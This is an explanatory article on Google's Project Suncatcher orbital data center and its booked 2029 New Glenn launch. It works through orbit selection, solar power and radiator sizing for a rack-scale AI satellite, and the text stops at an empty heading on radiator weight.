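# Google's 2029 New Glenn launch for Project Suncatcher, its orbital data center project

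## What did Google book, and what is Project Suncatcher?

Project Suncatcher is a Google research project on running artificial intelligence (AI) in space. Google wants to find out whether a network of solar-powered satellites, carrying its own AI chips and exchanging data by laser, could do work now done in data centers on the ground. Such a system is usually called an orbital data center, which means one or more satellites that do large-scale computing in space.

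On 19 November 2026 Google and Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos founded, announced plans to launch several computing satellites for the project on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket in the first quarter of 2029. Google has booked the whole rocket, whereas the one small prototype it has flown so far shared a rocket with other customers' satellites.

### The announcement

Google and Blue Origin each published a statement. Blue Origin's, headed "Google Selects Blue Origin's New Glenn for Project Suncatcher", announced a launch services agreement between the two, the usual contract between a rocket operator and a satellite owner. According to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026), Blue Origin intends to place the satellites in a sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar orbit whose plane turns once a year so that it keeps a constant angle to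 the Sun. Blue Origin put the computing capacity of each satellite at about one data-center rack, which is a single cabinet of servers.

Travis Beals, the senior director of Project Suncatcher, described the project as a "long-term moonshot to scale AI infrastructure in space" in Google's statement, *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (2026).

The two companies emphasize different purposes for the flight. Google wants to examine whether solar energy can support intensive computing in orbit, according to Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026). Jordan Charles, who runs the New Glenn business at Blue Origin, spoke of space-based computing and what it could do for the wider space economy. Blue Origin has a commercial reason to talk this way, since it wants more customers for the rocket. Reuters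 calls the project an experiment, and reports of the announcement mention no paying users or date for a service.

### What the companies did not disclose

Blue Origin gave neither the number of satellites nor the value of the contract, as EconoTimes noted. Reuters and EconoTimes also reported nothing on several other points that an outsider would need in order to judge the mission:

- the mass of each satellite, and of the whole load;
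- the electrical power that each satellite will generate and use;
- the altitude of the orbit;
- whether the satellites will work together over laser links or run separately;
- the company that will build them.

Planet, which operates Earth-imaging satellites, is an obvious candidate for the last of these because it built the first prototype with Google. But its known contract is narrower. *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* describes it as research and development for two small demonstration satellites, which Planet is basing on its new Owl satellite design with longer solar arrays. A satellite carrying a full rack would be a different and probably much larger machine.

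The maximum weight of each satellite depends on how many the rocket carries, which the word "several" leaves open. The Luxembourg Space Agency's company profile *Blue Origin* lists New Glenn's capacity as 45 metric tons to low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the Earth's surface. If the rocket could carry that full load for Google, five satellites could weigh 9 tons each, or ten could weigh 4.5 tons each, and those weights imply quite different designs. The actual limit will be lower because a rocket heading for a near-polar orbit gets no useful push from the Earth's rotation and needs more fuel to reach a higher altitude. Without the contract's value, nobody outside the two companies can work out the launch price per kilogram.

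### What a launch booking commits each side to

Under a launch services agreement, the customer buys transport rather than the rocket itself. The launch company agrees to carry the satellites to a specified orbit within a set period. It provides the rocket and launch site, attaches the satellites to the rocket and obtains the launch license. The customer pays, usually in installments as the work reaches milestones, and must deliver its satellites on time and within the rocket's limits on mass, size and vibration.

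Launch contracts normally let either side postpone. Long delays may bring fees or allow the customer to cancel. Launch companies tend to keep these terms confidential, and the reports on Google's booking don't include them, so it is unclear how much cancelling would cost either company.

Agreements also differ in how many launches the customer commits to buy. Amazon ordered 12 New Glenn launches for its satellite internet network, then named Project Kuiper, and took options on 15 more, which gave it the right but not the obligation to buy them later. Google reportedly booked a single mission.

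That mission is a dedicated launch, meaning that one customer buys the whole flight. The customer can choose the orbit and has the main say over timing, but it pays for the full flight even if its satellites don't use all the capacity. On a shared or "rideshare" flight, many customers buy small places and accept the operator's orbit and date. A dedicated launch can still carry satellites from several owners. Six days after the Google announcement, Blue Origin reported an agreement with the satellite company EnduroSat for two dedicated New Glenn launches, which EnduroSat will fill with its own customers' satellites.

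Google also calls the flight "heavy-lift". By a common convention, a heavy-lift rocket can carry 20 to 50 metric tons to low Earth orbit, and the 98-meter-tall New Glenn falls near the top of that range. A rocket of this class makes sense for Google only if the satellites are large or fairly numerous, so the choice of rocket is perhaps the best public clue to the size of the mission.

The launch target of the first quarter of 2029 is a planning date, as it is more than two years away. The launch company and its customer usually narrow such a target to a month and then to a day as the satellites and the rocket near completion, and dates in the space industry move later far more often than earlier. New Glenn itself was delayed. According to Physics Today's *Blue Origin announces planned heavy-lift rocket* (2016), Blue Origin hoped to have the rocket ready for test flights by 2020, but it first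 flew on 16 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

Google's launch won't necessarily face a similar delay. In 2016 Blue Origin still had to develop New Glenn, and finishing a new rocket is harder to schedule than flying an existing one. But New Glenn has had serious trouble since then, including an explosion at its launchpad in May 2026. The satellites could also cause a delay, since nobody outside the project knows how far their design has advanced.

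### A rack in orbit and a data center on the ground

The satellites will carry Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs, which Google designs for training and running AI models. Most of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers. A TPU does this very fast and in great volume, but it is less flexible than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, notes that Google already uses these chips in its data centers on Earth. The company is therefore trying to use its ordinary hardware in orbit, where engineers have traditionally preferred slower chips with special protection against radiation.

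A rack is a cabinet somewhat taller than a person. In an AI data center, it holds dozens of chips joined by short, very fast connections. It is a rough unit of measurement because manufacturers fit more computing power into a rack with each generation of chips. A rack from 2029 will probably far outperform one from 2026, and the companies' comparison does not make clear which they mean.

Even so, Google is planning a large step up from the prototype now in orbit. *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the prototype is about the size of a fridge and carries four TPUs. A satellite with a full rack would have to power and cool many times that number.

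One rack is tiny next to a large AI data center. Developers now plan their largest AI sites at around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor, and Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, foresees "gigawatt-scale constellations" in orbit eventually. A current rack of AI servers draws something like 100 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could power 10,000 racks. The number on the ground would be somewhat lower because cooling and other equipment also use power. If New Glenn carried ten satellites, a generous reading of "several", with one rack each, the whole mission would amount to about a thousandth of a gigawatt site.

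### From research announcement to booked rocket

Google made the project public a little over a year before it booked New Glenn. The main dates so far, and those still ahead, are:

- 4 November 2025: Google announces the project and publishes a first technical study. It plans to launch two prototype satellites with Planet by early 2027.
- 1 October 2026: The first prototype lifts off from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on a SpaceX Falcon 9, as part of a rideshare mission named Transporter-18.
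- Late October 2026: The prototype sends back its first response from an AI model.
- 19 November 2026: Google and Blue Origin announce the New Glenn agreement.
- Early 2027: Google's original target for having both prototypes in orbit.
- First quarter of 2029: The New Glenn launch.

Google's announcement, *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025), described the two prototypes as a "learning mission" to see how Google's chips and AI models behave in orbit. In a longer post the same day, Beals wrote that the mission would also test laser links between satellites for AI work shared by several of them.

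Google has now done part of this ahead of schedule. Its team contacted the first satellite soon after launch and found it operating as expected, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). At the end of the month, *We’re received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) reported the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit.

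The shared computing test needs two satellites, and only one is in orbit. EconoTimes pointed out that Blue Origin did not explain how the earlier two-satellite plan relates to the 2029 flight. The second prototype will probably fly first, and Google will probably use its results to design the larger satellites. That would leave about two years between the two-satellite test and the New Glenn launch, a short time to design, build and test a new type of spacecraft. Google may well have to settle much of the design before it has the results.

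### Why Google wants to compute in orbit

The growth of AI puts pressure on the electricity, land and cooling that data centers need. Reuters describes the mission as part of an effort to ease that pressure by moving computing into space. SpaceX and the startup Starcloud are also working on orbital data centers, and Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 satellites for its own system.

Google's main argument for computing in orbit is solar power. Beals wrote in 2025 that a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as on Earth and can generate power almost continuously. The panel has no clouds above it and hardly any night, so the satellite needs fewer batteries. Beals also argued that computing in orbit would limit demand on resources on the ground, and concluded that space "may be the best place to scale AI compute" in the future. The factor of eight is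 a best case for the panel alone and excludes the cost of building and launching the satellite.

The 2029 flight would be valuable to Google for what engineers learn from running a full rack in space. It will have no measurable effect on power grids, because a handful of racks uses too little power.

This fits the term Google has used from the start, "moonshot", which it applies to ambitious long-term projects with no assurance of success. *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026) still used the term a week before the first prototype flew. In 2025 Beals compared the project with Google's work on quantum computers and self-driving cars. The cars became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers, but Google had started on them more than 15 years earlier. Companies naturally choose their successes for such comparisons, but if Suncatcher took as long as Waymo,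 it would become a working business around 2040.

In its cost study, Google also expects launch prices to fall far enough only by the mid-2030s. Beals listed cooling, fast communication with the ground and reliability in orbit as engineering problems still to be solved. De Selding reports that Planet tried to excite investors about the Google contract while acknowledging that the technology is years away.

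Press coverage has raised doubts about launch costs, the difficulty of getting rid of heat, and debris. Reuters mentions the first two, and Tom's Hardware's *Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin reveals 51,600 satellite space data center plans* calls Blue Origin's proposed satellites "space clutter".

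## Why a sun-synchronous orbit, and how much power would each satellite need?

A satellite's orbit determines how much sunlight its panels can collect. In a typical low orbit, a satellite spends about 30 minutes of every 90 in the Earth's shadow, where its panels generate no power. A data center in that orbit would need heavy batteries to keep working.

The technical study behind Project Suncatcher, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), proposes a dawn-dusk orbit, a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night and is therefore in sunlight almost all the time. The study's worked example has an altitude of 650 km.

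### How the Earth's bulge turns an orbit

If the Earth were a perfect sphere, an orbit's plane would keep the same direction relative to the stars. But as the Earth travels around the Sun, the Sun's direction changes by 360 degrees a year, or just under 1 degree a day. An orbit that faced the Sun squarely in March would be roughly edge-on to it by June. To keep facing the Sun, the plane has to turn at the same rate.

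The Earth's shape can do this without any fuel. Because the Earth rotates, it bulges at the equator, where its radius is about 21 km larger than at the poles. The bulge turns the orbit in four steps:

1. A satellite crosses the equator heading north. The extra mass around the equator now pulls it slightly back toward the equator.
2. This pull brings the satellite back to the equator a little sooner than a perfect sphere would, so it crosses slightly short of the old crossing point.
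3. The bulge has the same effect south of the equator. With every orbit, both crossing points therefore slip backward, against the satellite's direction of travel.
4. As the crossing points move around the equator, the whole plane turns with them about the Earth's axis. Its tilt hardly changes.

The direction the plane turns depends on the orbit's inclination, the angle between its plane and the equator. Below 90 degrees, the satellite travels eastward, in the same direction as the Earth's rotation, and the plane turns west. At exactly 90 degrees, the satellite passes over both poles and the plane does not turn. Above 90 degrees, the satellite travels westward and the plane turns east. The plane of a sun-synchronous orbit must turn east to follow the Sun, which appears to move east against the stars, so the orbit needs an inclination somewhat above 90 degrees.

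As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Space AI Infrastructure*, explain, engineers choose the altitude and inclination together so that the plane turns once a year. For a circular orbit, the rule is:

cos i = −(a / 12,352 km)^(7/2)

Here i is the inclination and a is the satellite's distance from the center of the Earth. The exponent combines two effects of distance. The bulge's effect on each orbit decreases with the square of the distance, and the number of orbits per day decreases with the distance to the power 3/2. At 12,352 km the formula gives an inclination of 180 degrees, which means the satellite orbits directly above the equator, opposite to the Earth's rotation. No larger circular orbit can be sun-synchronous.

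For Google's 650 km, the calculation is:

- The distance from the Earth's center is 6,378 + 650 = 7,028 km.
- 7,028 / 12,352 = 0.569.
- 0.569 to the power 7/2 is 0.139, so cos i = −0.139.
- The inclination i is about 98 degrees.

A sun-synchronous orbit needs an inclination of 97.4 degrees at 500 km and 98.6 degrees at 800 km. The angle has to be fairly exact. If a rocket released a satellite at 650 km with an inclination error of 0.1 degree, its orbital plane would drift about 4.5 degrees relative to the Sun in a year, and the satellite would have to use fuel to correct it.

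### Following the line between day and night

The operator of a sun-synchronous satellite still has to choose the orbit's angle to the Sun. Many Earth-imaging satellites cross the equator in mid-morning, when the light suits their cameras, and then pass through the Earth's shadow on the night side. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes over places where the Sun is rising or setting. Its orbital plane faces the Sun, so for most of the year the Earth never blocks its sunlight.

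Some eclipses remain because the Earth's axis tilts by 23.4 degrees and the orbit, inclined at 98 degrees, passes 8 degrees from the poles. Around one solstice these two angles add up to about 31 degrees, and the satellite crosses the edge of the Earth's shadow on each orbit. This happens around either the June or the December solstice, depending on whether the satellite travels north over the equator at dusk or at dawn.

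At 650 km, the eclipse season lasts about three months. The longest eclipse lasts about 20 minutes of a 98-minute orbit, and the satellite is in sunlight for about 96% of the year. Eclipses disappear only above about 1,400 km. Wang and colleagues give 700 to 1,200 km as the typical range for dawn-dusk orbits, so most designers evidently accept some eclipses to fly lower.

It is less clear whether Google and Blue Origin have committed to a dawn-dusk orbit. Blue Origin specified a sun-synchronous orbit, according to EconoTimes, and Reuters reports that the satellites will have near-continuous sunlight. Neither outlet names a dawn-dusk orbit, but a satellite that is both sun-synchronous and almost always in sunlight must be in one or very close to it.

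Google's 2025 study calls for a dawn-dusk orbit, and Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* also describes the project as using one. Scientific American reports that most proposals for orbital data centers use the same type of orbit. Google very probably plans to use it for the 2029 flight too, though perhaps not at 650 km.

### Does a panel in orbit really collect eight times as much?

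The eightfold advantage that Beals cited is over a panel at a mid-latitude site, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues specify. Simple division can test it. Above the atmosphere, a panel that faces the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square meter (W/m²). On the ground, night, clouds, the low winter Sun and the air itself reduce the year-round average to a fraction of that. The averages here are approximate and apply to level ground:

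| Site | Average sunlight, day and night | 1,361 W/m² divided by the average |
|---|---|---|
| London | 115 W/m² | 12 |
| New York | 170 W/m² | 8 |
| Mojave Desert, California | 245 W/m² | 5.6 |
| Atacama Desert, Chile | 300 W/m² | 4.5 |

Google's figure is therefore accurate for a place like New York, but too low for cloudy northern Europe and too high for a desert. Eclipses at 650 km would reduce the ratio for New York from 8 to 7.7.

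A desert is the fairer comparison, since a company that wants to run a data center on solar power can choose a sunny site. Large solar farms also mount their panels on trackers that follow the Sun, which might raise the yield by a quarter and bring the ratio for the Mojave down to about 4.5. Solar cells are also a little less efficient in space, because much of the additional light there is ultraviolet or infrared, which they convert poorly. An advantage of four or five times is still large, but it's only about half of Google's figure.

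The steadiness of the supply may matter more than the extra energy. A data center that ran only on its own solar farm would have to store enough electricity for a night of 12 hours or more, plus a reserve for cloudy days. A satellite at 650 km needs to store enough for 20 minutes at most. Benjamin Lee, a computer architect at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American that continuous solar energy could solve the long-standing problem of powering data centers with low carbon emissions. However, most data centers on Earth use the grid at night, so for their owners the relevant comparison is between the cost of power in orbit and the price of grid electricity.

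### How much power does a rack of TPUs use?

Google has published enough about its data centers to estimate how much power each 2029 satellite might need. In 2025 it introduced Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, and said a full group of 9,216 chips uses nearly 10 megawatts. Google puts 64 chips in a rack, so the group fills 144 racks, and each rack draws about 70 kilowatts (kW).

Racks from other companies need more power. SpaceX has proposed an AI satellite that would supply 120 kW to its computers, according to Wang and colleagues, who compare that figure to the demand of a rack of Nvidia's AI chips.

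For an illustrative satellite, 100 kW is a convenient round number between the two. **The 100 kW is an assumption, and it covers everything on board, including the computers, radios and pumps.** It is about as much electricity as 80 average American homes use. Nearly all of it would turn into heat, which the satellite would have to get rid of through large radiators.

The assumption could be much too low or much too high. Google's engineers predicted in 2025 that AI racks would need more than 500 kW each before 2030. If Blue Origin's comparison refers to a rack of that kind, each satellite would need five times as much power as assumed here. But Google could use an older generation of chips or fill the rack only partly, and either would make a first large satellite easier to build. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did not specify the number of TPUs per satellite, which they said would depend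 on cost and engineering.

### The solar array for 100 kW

The best solar cells in common use on satellites consist of several layers, each of which captures a different part of the sunlight. They convert about 30% of it into electricity, or 408 of the 1,361 watts that fall on each square meter. Reasonable allowances for the losses are:

- 10% for gaps between the cells and for the frame;
- 5% because the cells work less well when hot;
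- 8% in the wiring and in converting the voltage;
- 10% for radiation damage to the cells over five years.

Together these losses leave about 71% of the original output, or 290 watts per square meter. At that rate, producing 100,000 watts takes an array of about 345 square meters, roughly a third larger than a tennis court. Cheaper silicon cells with an efficiency of 20% would need about 520 square meters, or two tennis courts.

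Both results assume that the panels turn to face the Sun. Panels fixed parallel to the orbit's plane would lose up to 15% of their output around the solstice when eclipses occur.

These sizes are enough only while the satellite is in sunlight. To compute at full power through an eclipse, it needs a battery, which the array has to recharge during the rest of the orbit. The table compares a dawn-dusk orbit with the least favorable sun-synchronous orbit, which crosses the equator at noon and midnight. Both orbits are at 650 km. The array sizes assume the 30% cells and exclude battery losses.

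| 100 kW satellite | Dawn-dusk orbit | Noon-midnight orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the year in sunlight | 96% | 64% |
| Longest eclipse | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Eclipses per year | about 1,300 | about 5,400 |
| Energy used in the longest eclipse | 33 kWh | 59 kWh |
| Array needed to compute without a break | 430 m² | 540 m² |

More eclipses require a heavier battery, because it discharges during each one and recharges afterward. Over five years, the battery in the noon-midnight orbit would go through about 27,000 cycles. To help it last, engineers might let it discharge by only 30% each time, which requires a battery of about 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh). In the dawn-dusk orbit, with 6,500 cycles, they could allow perhaps 50%, and 66 kWh would be enough. At 150 watt-hours per kilogram, a plausible value for a complete satellite battery, each satellite would be nearly 0.9 tons lighter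 in the dawn-dusk orbit.

Google could save even more by slowing the chips or switching them off during eclipses. It would lose at most about 4% of the year's computing, and the smaller array of 345 square meters would then be enough. Interruptions complicate the software, though. In *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report measurements from a Chinese research satellite, BUPT-1, showing that energy and heat limited how much of its computing capacity it could use. They argue that software in orbit should schedule its work around forecasts of both. A dawn-dusk orbit would make energy much easier to forecast.

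A 100 kW array would be very large for a satellite, but engineers have built larger ones. The largest communications satellites generate roughly 20 to 30 kW. SpaceX's Starlink V2 Mini internet satellites, which it began launching in 2023, each carry about 105 square meters of panels, less than a third of the smaller array's area.

The International Space Station is the closest match in power. Its original arrays cover about 2,500 square meters and produce 84 to 120 kW. They are so much bigger because their cells are old and inefficient and the station passes through the Earth's shadow on nearly every orbit. NASA has since added newer arrays that roll out. Each measures about 18 by 6 meters and generates over 20 kW, so five could power the illustrative satellite. Those five would cover about 550 square meters, which suggests that 345 square meters is optimistic for real hardware.

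At 100 kW, the whole satellite might weigh about 4 metric tons, based on the 40 kg per kilowatt that Wang and colleagues use as a representative ratio for orbital data centers. The first satellites could easily be heavier, because Google would have to achieve this ratio with a spacecraft several times as powerful as today's largest communications satellites.

### What the orbit costs

Launching into a near-polar orbit takes extra fuel. A rocket launched due east from Cape Canaveral in Florida gets about 0.4 km per second of its speed from the Earth's rotation. A rocket headed for an inclination of 98 degrees has to cancel that eastward motion and fly slightly west. For an orbit at 650 km, this adds about 0.5 km per second to the speed the rocket must supply.

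The satellites would also pass through more radiation than they would in an orbit near the equator. The Earth's magnetic field deflects many charged particles from the Sun and deep space, but it guides some down toward the poles. The outer of the Earth's two main radiation belts also comes closest to the ground at high latitudes. A satellite at 650 km crosses the polar regions about 29 times a day. It also regularly crosses an area over the South Atlantic where the inner belt dips low.

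Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate a radiation dose of about 150 rad a year for this type of orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation energy. The dose would come mainly from protons and cosmic rays that pass through the shielding.

Contact with any one ground station is brief. A satellite at 650 km that passes directly overhead stays at least 10 degrees above the horizon for about nine minutes, and most passes are shorter because the satellite flies by to one side. A station at middle latitudes would be able to contact it on only a handful of passes a day, around dawn and dusk. Stations near the poles can contact it on almost every orbit, which is why many satellite operators use antennas in Svalbard, the Norwegian islands in the Arctic.

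How much this matters depends on the work. A written answer from an AI model is small enough to send in a moment, but a user would have to wait for the satellite to come into view. Large files need more contact time. Wang and colleagues give the example of an imaging satellite that sends data down at 220 megabits per second. At that speed, one terabyte, about the size of a large AI model, would take 10 hours to transfer, or 67 passes of nine minutes each.

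Wang and colleagues propose sending everyday users' requests and the answers through a separate network of communications satellites, so that users always have a satellite overhead. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that a dawn-dusk orbit will increase the delay to some places on the ground. They consider radio links good enough for a pilot project and expect to need lasers later.

A much higher orbit would ease some of these problems. A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, stays over the same point on the ground and has sunlight about 99% of the time. But a signal takes about 240 milliseconds to travel up and back, according to Wang and colleagues, compared with 4 milliseconds for a satellite at 600 km. Reaching that orbit also takes far more energy. In its study, Google chose low Earth orbit for the shorter delay and cheaper launch.

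Dawn-dusk orbits near one altitude also occupy a narrow band that several companies want to use. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues believe the band has room for terawatts of computing. A single terawatt would take ten million satellites of 100 kW each, and crowding would become a serious danger long before that.

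## How can a satellite get rid of a server rack's heat?

A satellite that uses 100 kilowatts (kW) of electricity, the illustrative figure for one rack, has to get rid of nearly 100 kW of heat. A data center on the ground passes its heat to the outside air, often by evaporating water. A satellite has no air around it, so it has to emit the heat as infrared light from large panels called radiators.

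A radiator of about 90 square meters, roughly a quarter of the solar array's area, would be enough for one rack. Its weight is much less certain. It would weigh about a ton or less according to design studies, but five to ten tons if it were built like the radiators on the International Space Station.

### Why the electricity turns into heat

A chip contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. When one switches, a small charge flows through wires and silicon, and their resistance turns the electrical energy into heat. Current that leaks through switched-off transistors also produces heat. A chip does no mechanical work and stores no energy, and its output carries practically none away. Since energy cannot disappear, practically all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat that has to be removed.

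Radio and laser links send a little of the satellite's energy away as signals instead of turning it into heat. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, treats this as negligible and sizes the radiator for the satellite's full electrical power. The solar array also heats up because it converts only part of the sunlight it absorbs into electricity, but it can radiate that heat from its own surfaces.

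Air cools a chip because air molecules touch the hot surface, pick up energy and move away. A vacuum has almost no molecules, so a fan would have nothing to blow. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason. Deep space is about 3 degrees above absolute zero, but the cold helps only because deep space sends almost no heat back to the radiator.

### From the chip to the radiator

Inside the satellite, heat can still travel through metal and fluids. It reaches space in four steps:

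1. The chip warms a cold plate, a metal block pressed against it.
2. A fluid picks up the heat from the cold plate.
3. The fluid flows to the radiator and warms its surface.
4. The surface emits infrared light.

Engineers can move the fluid with a heat pipe or a pumped loop. A heat pipe is a sealed tube with a little liquid inside. The liquid evaporates at the hot end, and the vapor flows to the cold end, where it condenses and releases its heat. A porous lining called a wick draws the liquid back, much as a paper towel soaks up water. A heat pipe has no mechanical parts to wear out, but it can carry only a limited amount of heat over a limited distance.

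A pumped loop can carry more heat over longer distances. If water warms by 10°C as it passes the chips, removing 100 kW takes about 2.4 kilograms of water per second. Limiting the warming to 5°C would help keep the chips cool but would double the required flow, and pumping power can rise faster than the flow.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose cooling Project Suncatcher's TPUs with heat pipes and radiators. They call cooling a critical challenge for chips that use so much power in a small space, and they prefer to move the heat without pumps for reliability. They do not say how large the radiators would be.

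Google's satellites will have no crew to repair a failed cooling system, so reliability matters. On the International Space Station, water collects heat inside and passes it to loops of liquid ammonia outside, and pumps send the ammonia through radiators, according to NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021). *International Space Station's Cooling System* recounts that one ammonia pump failed in 2010 and astronauts had to replace it on spacewalks.

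If cooling fails, the chips overheat quickly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) considers a 25 kg computing unit that uses 5 kW. Without cooling, it would warm by 0.4°C per second and use up a 25°C safety margin in about a minute. The satellite would have to cut the power automatically within seconds, because moving the work to other chips takes too long to save the hardware.

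Heat flows only from hotter to colder things, so the temperature drops at each step from the chip to the radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's Rubin chip runs at 85 to 90°C when its coolant is at 45°C. The chip has to slow down at 105°C, so the paper puts the upper limit for the coolant at about 60°C. If TPUs behave similarly, a radiator could not be much hotter than 60°C.

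### How large must the radiator be?

The heat that a radiator loses follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσA(T⁴ − T_env⁴)

The symbols mean:

- P is the net heat radiated, in watts.
- ε is the emissivity, which compares the surface with a perfect emitter. It ranges from 0 to 1.
- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴.
- A is the emitting area in square meters. A flat panel that radiates from both faces has twice the emitting area of its outline.
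- T is the temperature of the radiator's surface in kelvins (K), which are degrees Celsius plus 273.
- T_env is the effective temperature of the surroundings, which accounts for the heat that the radiator absorbs from them.

For a two-sided panel at 330 K (57°C) with an emissivity of 0.9, surrounded only by deep space, T_env is close to zero and the calculation is:

- 330⁴ × σ = 672 W/m², the output of a perfect emitter.
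- 672 × 0.9 = 605 W/m² from each face.
- 605 × 2 = 1,210 watts from each square meter of panel.
- 100,000 / 1,210 = 83 square meters.

Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller. The same satellite would need 121 square meters at 300 K (27°C) but only 65 at 350 K (77°C), so raising the absolute temperature by one-sixth cuts the area by almost half.

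The chips limit how hot the radiator can run. With a radiator at 350 K (77°C), the chip could be only 28°C hotter than the radiator before it reached 105°C, and with Rubin's current cooling the difference is more than 40°C. Gaalema and colleagues consider a radiator that hot only with a speculative new cooling system. Turyshev uses 350 K in his main example, though he warns that high-performance processors generally need to stay well below their maximum temperature to run efficiently and last. A radiator at 330 K is already close to the limit for a conventional liquid-cooled rack.

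Hot chips also waste more power. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that raising the coolant from 35 to 60°C would add about a third to the energy an AI model needs to produce each token, a short piece of text. They extrapolated this from a single published operating point, so the exact figure is doubtful. If they are roughly right, running the radiator hotter to make it smaller would require a larger solar array for the same work.

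### Heat from the Sun and the Earth

A radiator near the Earth also absorbs heat. White coatings reflect most of the sunlight, but a radiator that faces the Sun and absorbs 20% of the 1,361 W/m² that reaches it still takes in 272 W/m². The satellite has to radiate this heat along with the heat from its chips.

Turning a radiator panel edge-on to the Sun keeps nearly all direct sunlight off it. The International Space Station does this with motorized joints whenever it is in sunlight. In the Earth's shadow, it turns the radiators to face the Earth so that the ammonia coolant does not freeze. Each joint weighs 420 kg, according to NASA.

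In a dawn-dusk orbit, the Sun stays on nearly the same side of the satellite. The solar array faces the Sun, and a radiator fixed at right angles to the array stays edge-on to the Sun without needing a joint. If the satellite also rotates once per orbit, the radiator can stay edge-on to the Earth as well. Around the solstices, the Sun moves up to 31 degrees from its ideal position. The satellite can tilt to follow it, but the radiator then absorbs a little more heat from the Earth.

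The Earth's heat is harder to avoid because the planet fills so much of the view from low orbit. It emits about 240 W/m² of infrared light on average. At 650 km, each face of a panel edge-on to the Earth would absorb about 52 W/m². Sunlight reflected from the Earth adds very little in a dawn-dusk orbit because the ground below is in twilight.

The table gives the panel area for 100 kW with these values. Both of the last two columns include the Earth's heat.

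| Radiator temperature | No absorbed heat | Edge-on to the Sun | Facing the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 121 m² | 138 m² | 222 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 83 m² | 90 m² | 120 m² |
| 350 K (77°C) | 65 m² | 70 m² | 87 m² |

In the formula, turning the panel edge-on lowers T_env from 246 K to 178 K. This reduces the area needed for a radiator at 330 K by 30 square meters, or a quarter. The saving is larger for a cooler radiator because it emits less heat.

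A real radiator would be somewhat larger, because parts of the satellite block its view of space and its surface is never equally warm everywhere. Turyshev allows for a partly blocked view and for 150 W/m² of absorbed heat, about three times the value used here. Under his assumptions, radiating 100 kW at 350 K would require 200 square meters of emitting surface. If both faces can radiate freely, that is a 100-square-meter panel, compared with 70 square meters in the table.

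### Solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel

Most designs have separate solar arrays, computers and radiators. Gaalema and colleagues propose combining all three in a square panel 1.7 meters on a side, which would supply 1 kW to its own chips. From the sunlit side to the dark side, the panel consists of:

- thin solar cells;
- a gap of 4 mm that keeps most of the cells' heat away from the back;
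- a vapor chamber 2 mm deep, which is a flat heat pipe containing water;
- an aluminum sheet 0.25 mm thick, which serves as the radiator.

The computing module measures only 7 by 20 cm and sits in the middle of the panel, between the solar cells and a vapor chamber that spreads the module's heat across the whole back. The back serves as the radiator and is always in the panel's own shade. Because it is as large as the solar array, it can run at about 35°C and keep the chips near 40°C. The system needs no pump, and the heat never travels much more than a meter.

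Gaalema and colleagues point out that the panel would weigh 3.1 kg per square meter, about half as much as the Space Station's newest solar arrays alone. The radiator accounts for most of this weight because it also supports the cells. A complete satellite would have about 16,000 panels in a sheet 20 meters wide and 2.2 km long. It would weigh 150 tons and provide 16 megawatts, or about 9 kg per kilowatt. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt for a conventional satellite.

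This design is a concept, and almost every component would have to be custom-made. It assumes thin solar cells that combine silicon with perovskite, a newer solar material, and are 27% efficient. Neither these cells nor the chips have yet passed the radiation tests the design requires. Gaalema and colleagues have made only a rough thermal analysis and list a detailed simulation as future work. They consider the most important structural risk to investigate to be the long sheet's tendency to twist.

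They also seem to underestimate the heat from the Earth. In comparing designs, they allow 12 W/m² at an altitude of 1,000 km, but the geometry used for the table above gives about 43 W/m². The difference would warm the radiator by roughly 5°C. The design would still work, but it would lose some of its advantage in chip temperature.

The full satellite is meant for SpaceX's much larger Starship rocket and would weigh over three times as much as New Glenn can lift. A 100 kW version would need 100 panels weighing about 0.9 tons in total, plus a central hub for control and propulsion. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect integrated designs eventually, but have so far assumed separate parts in their own work. Google will probably use separate radiators in 2029 too, since an integrated design depends on so much untested hardware.

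### How much would the radiator weigh?

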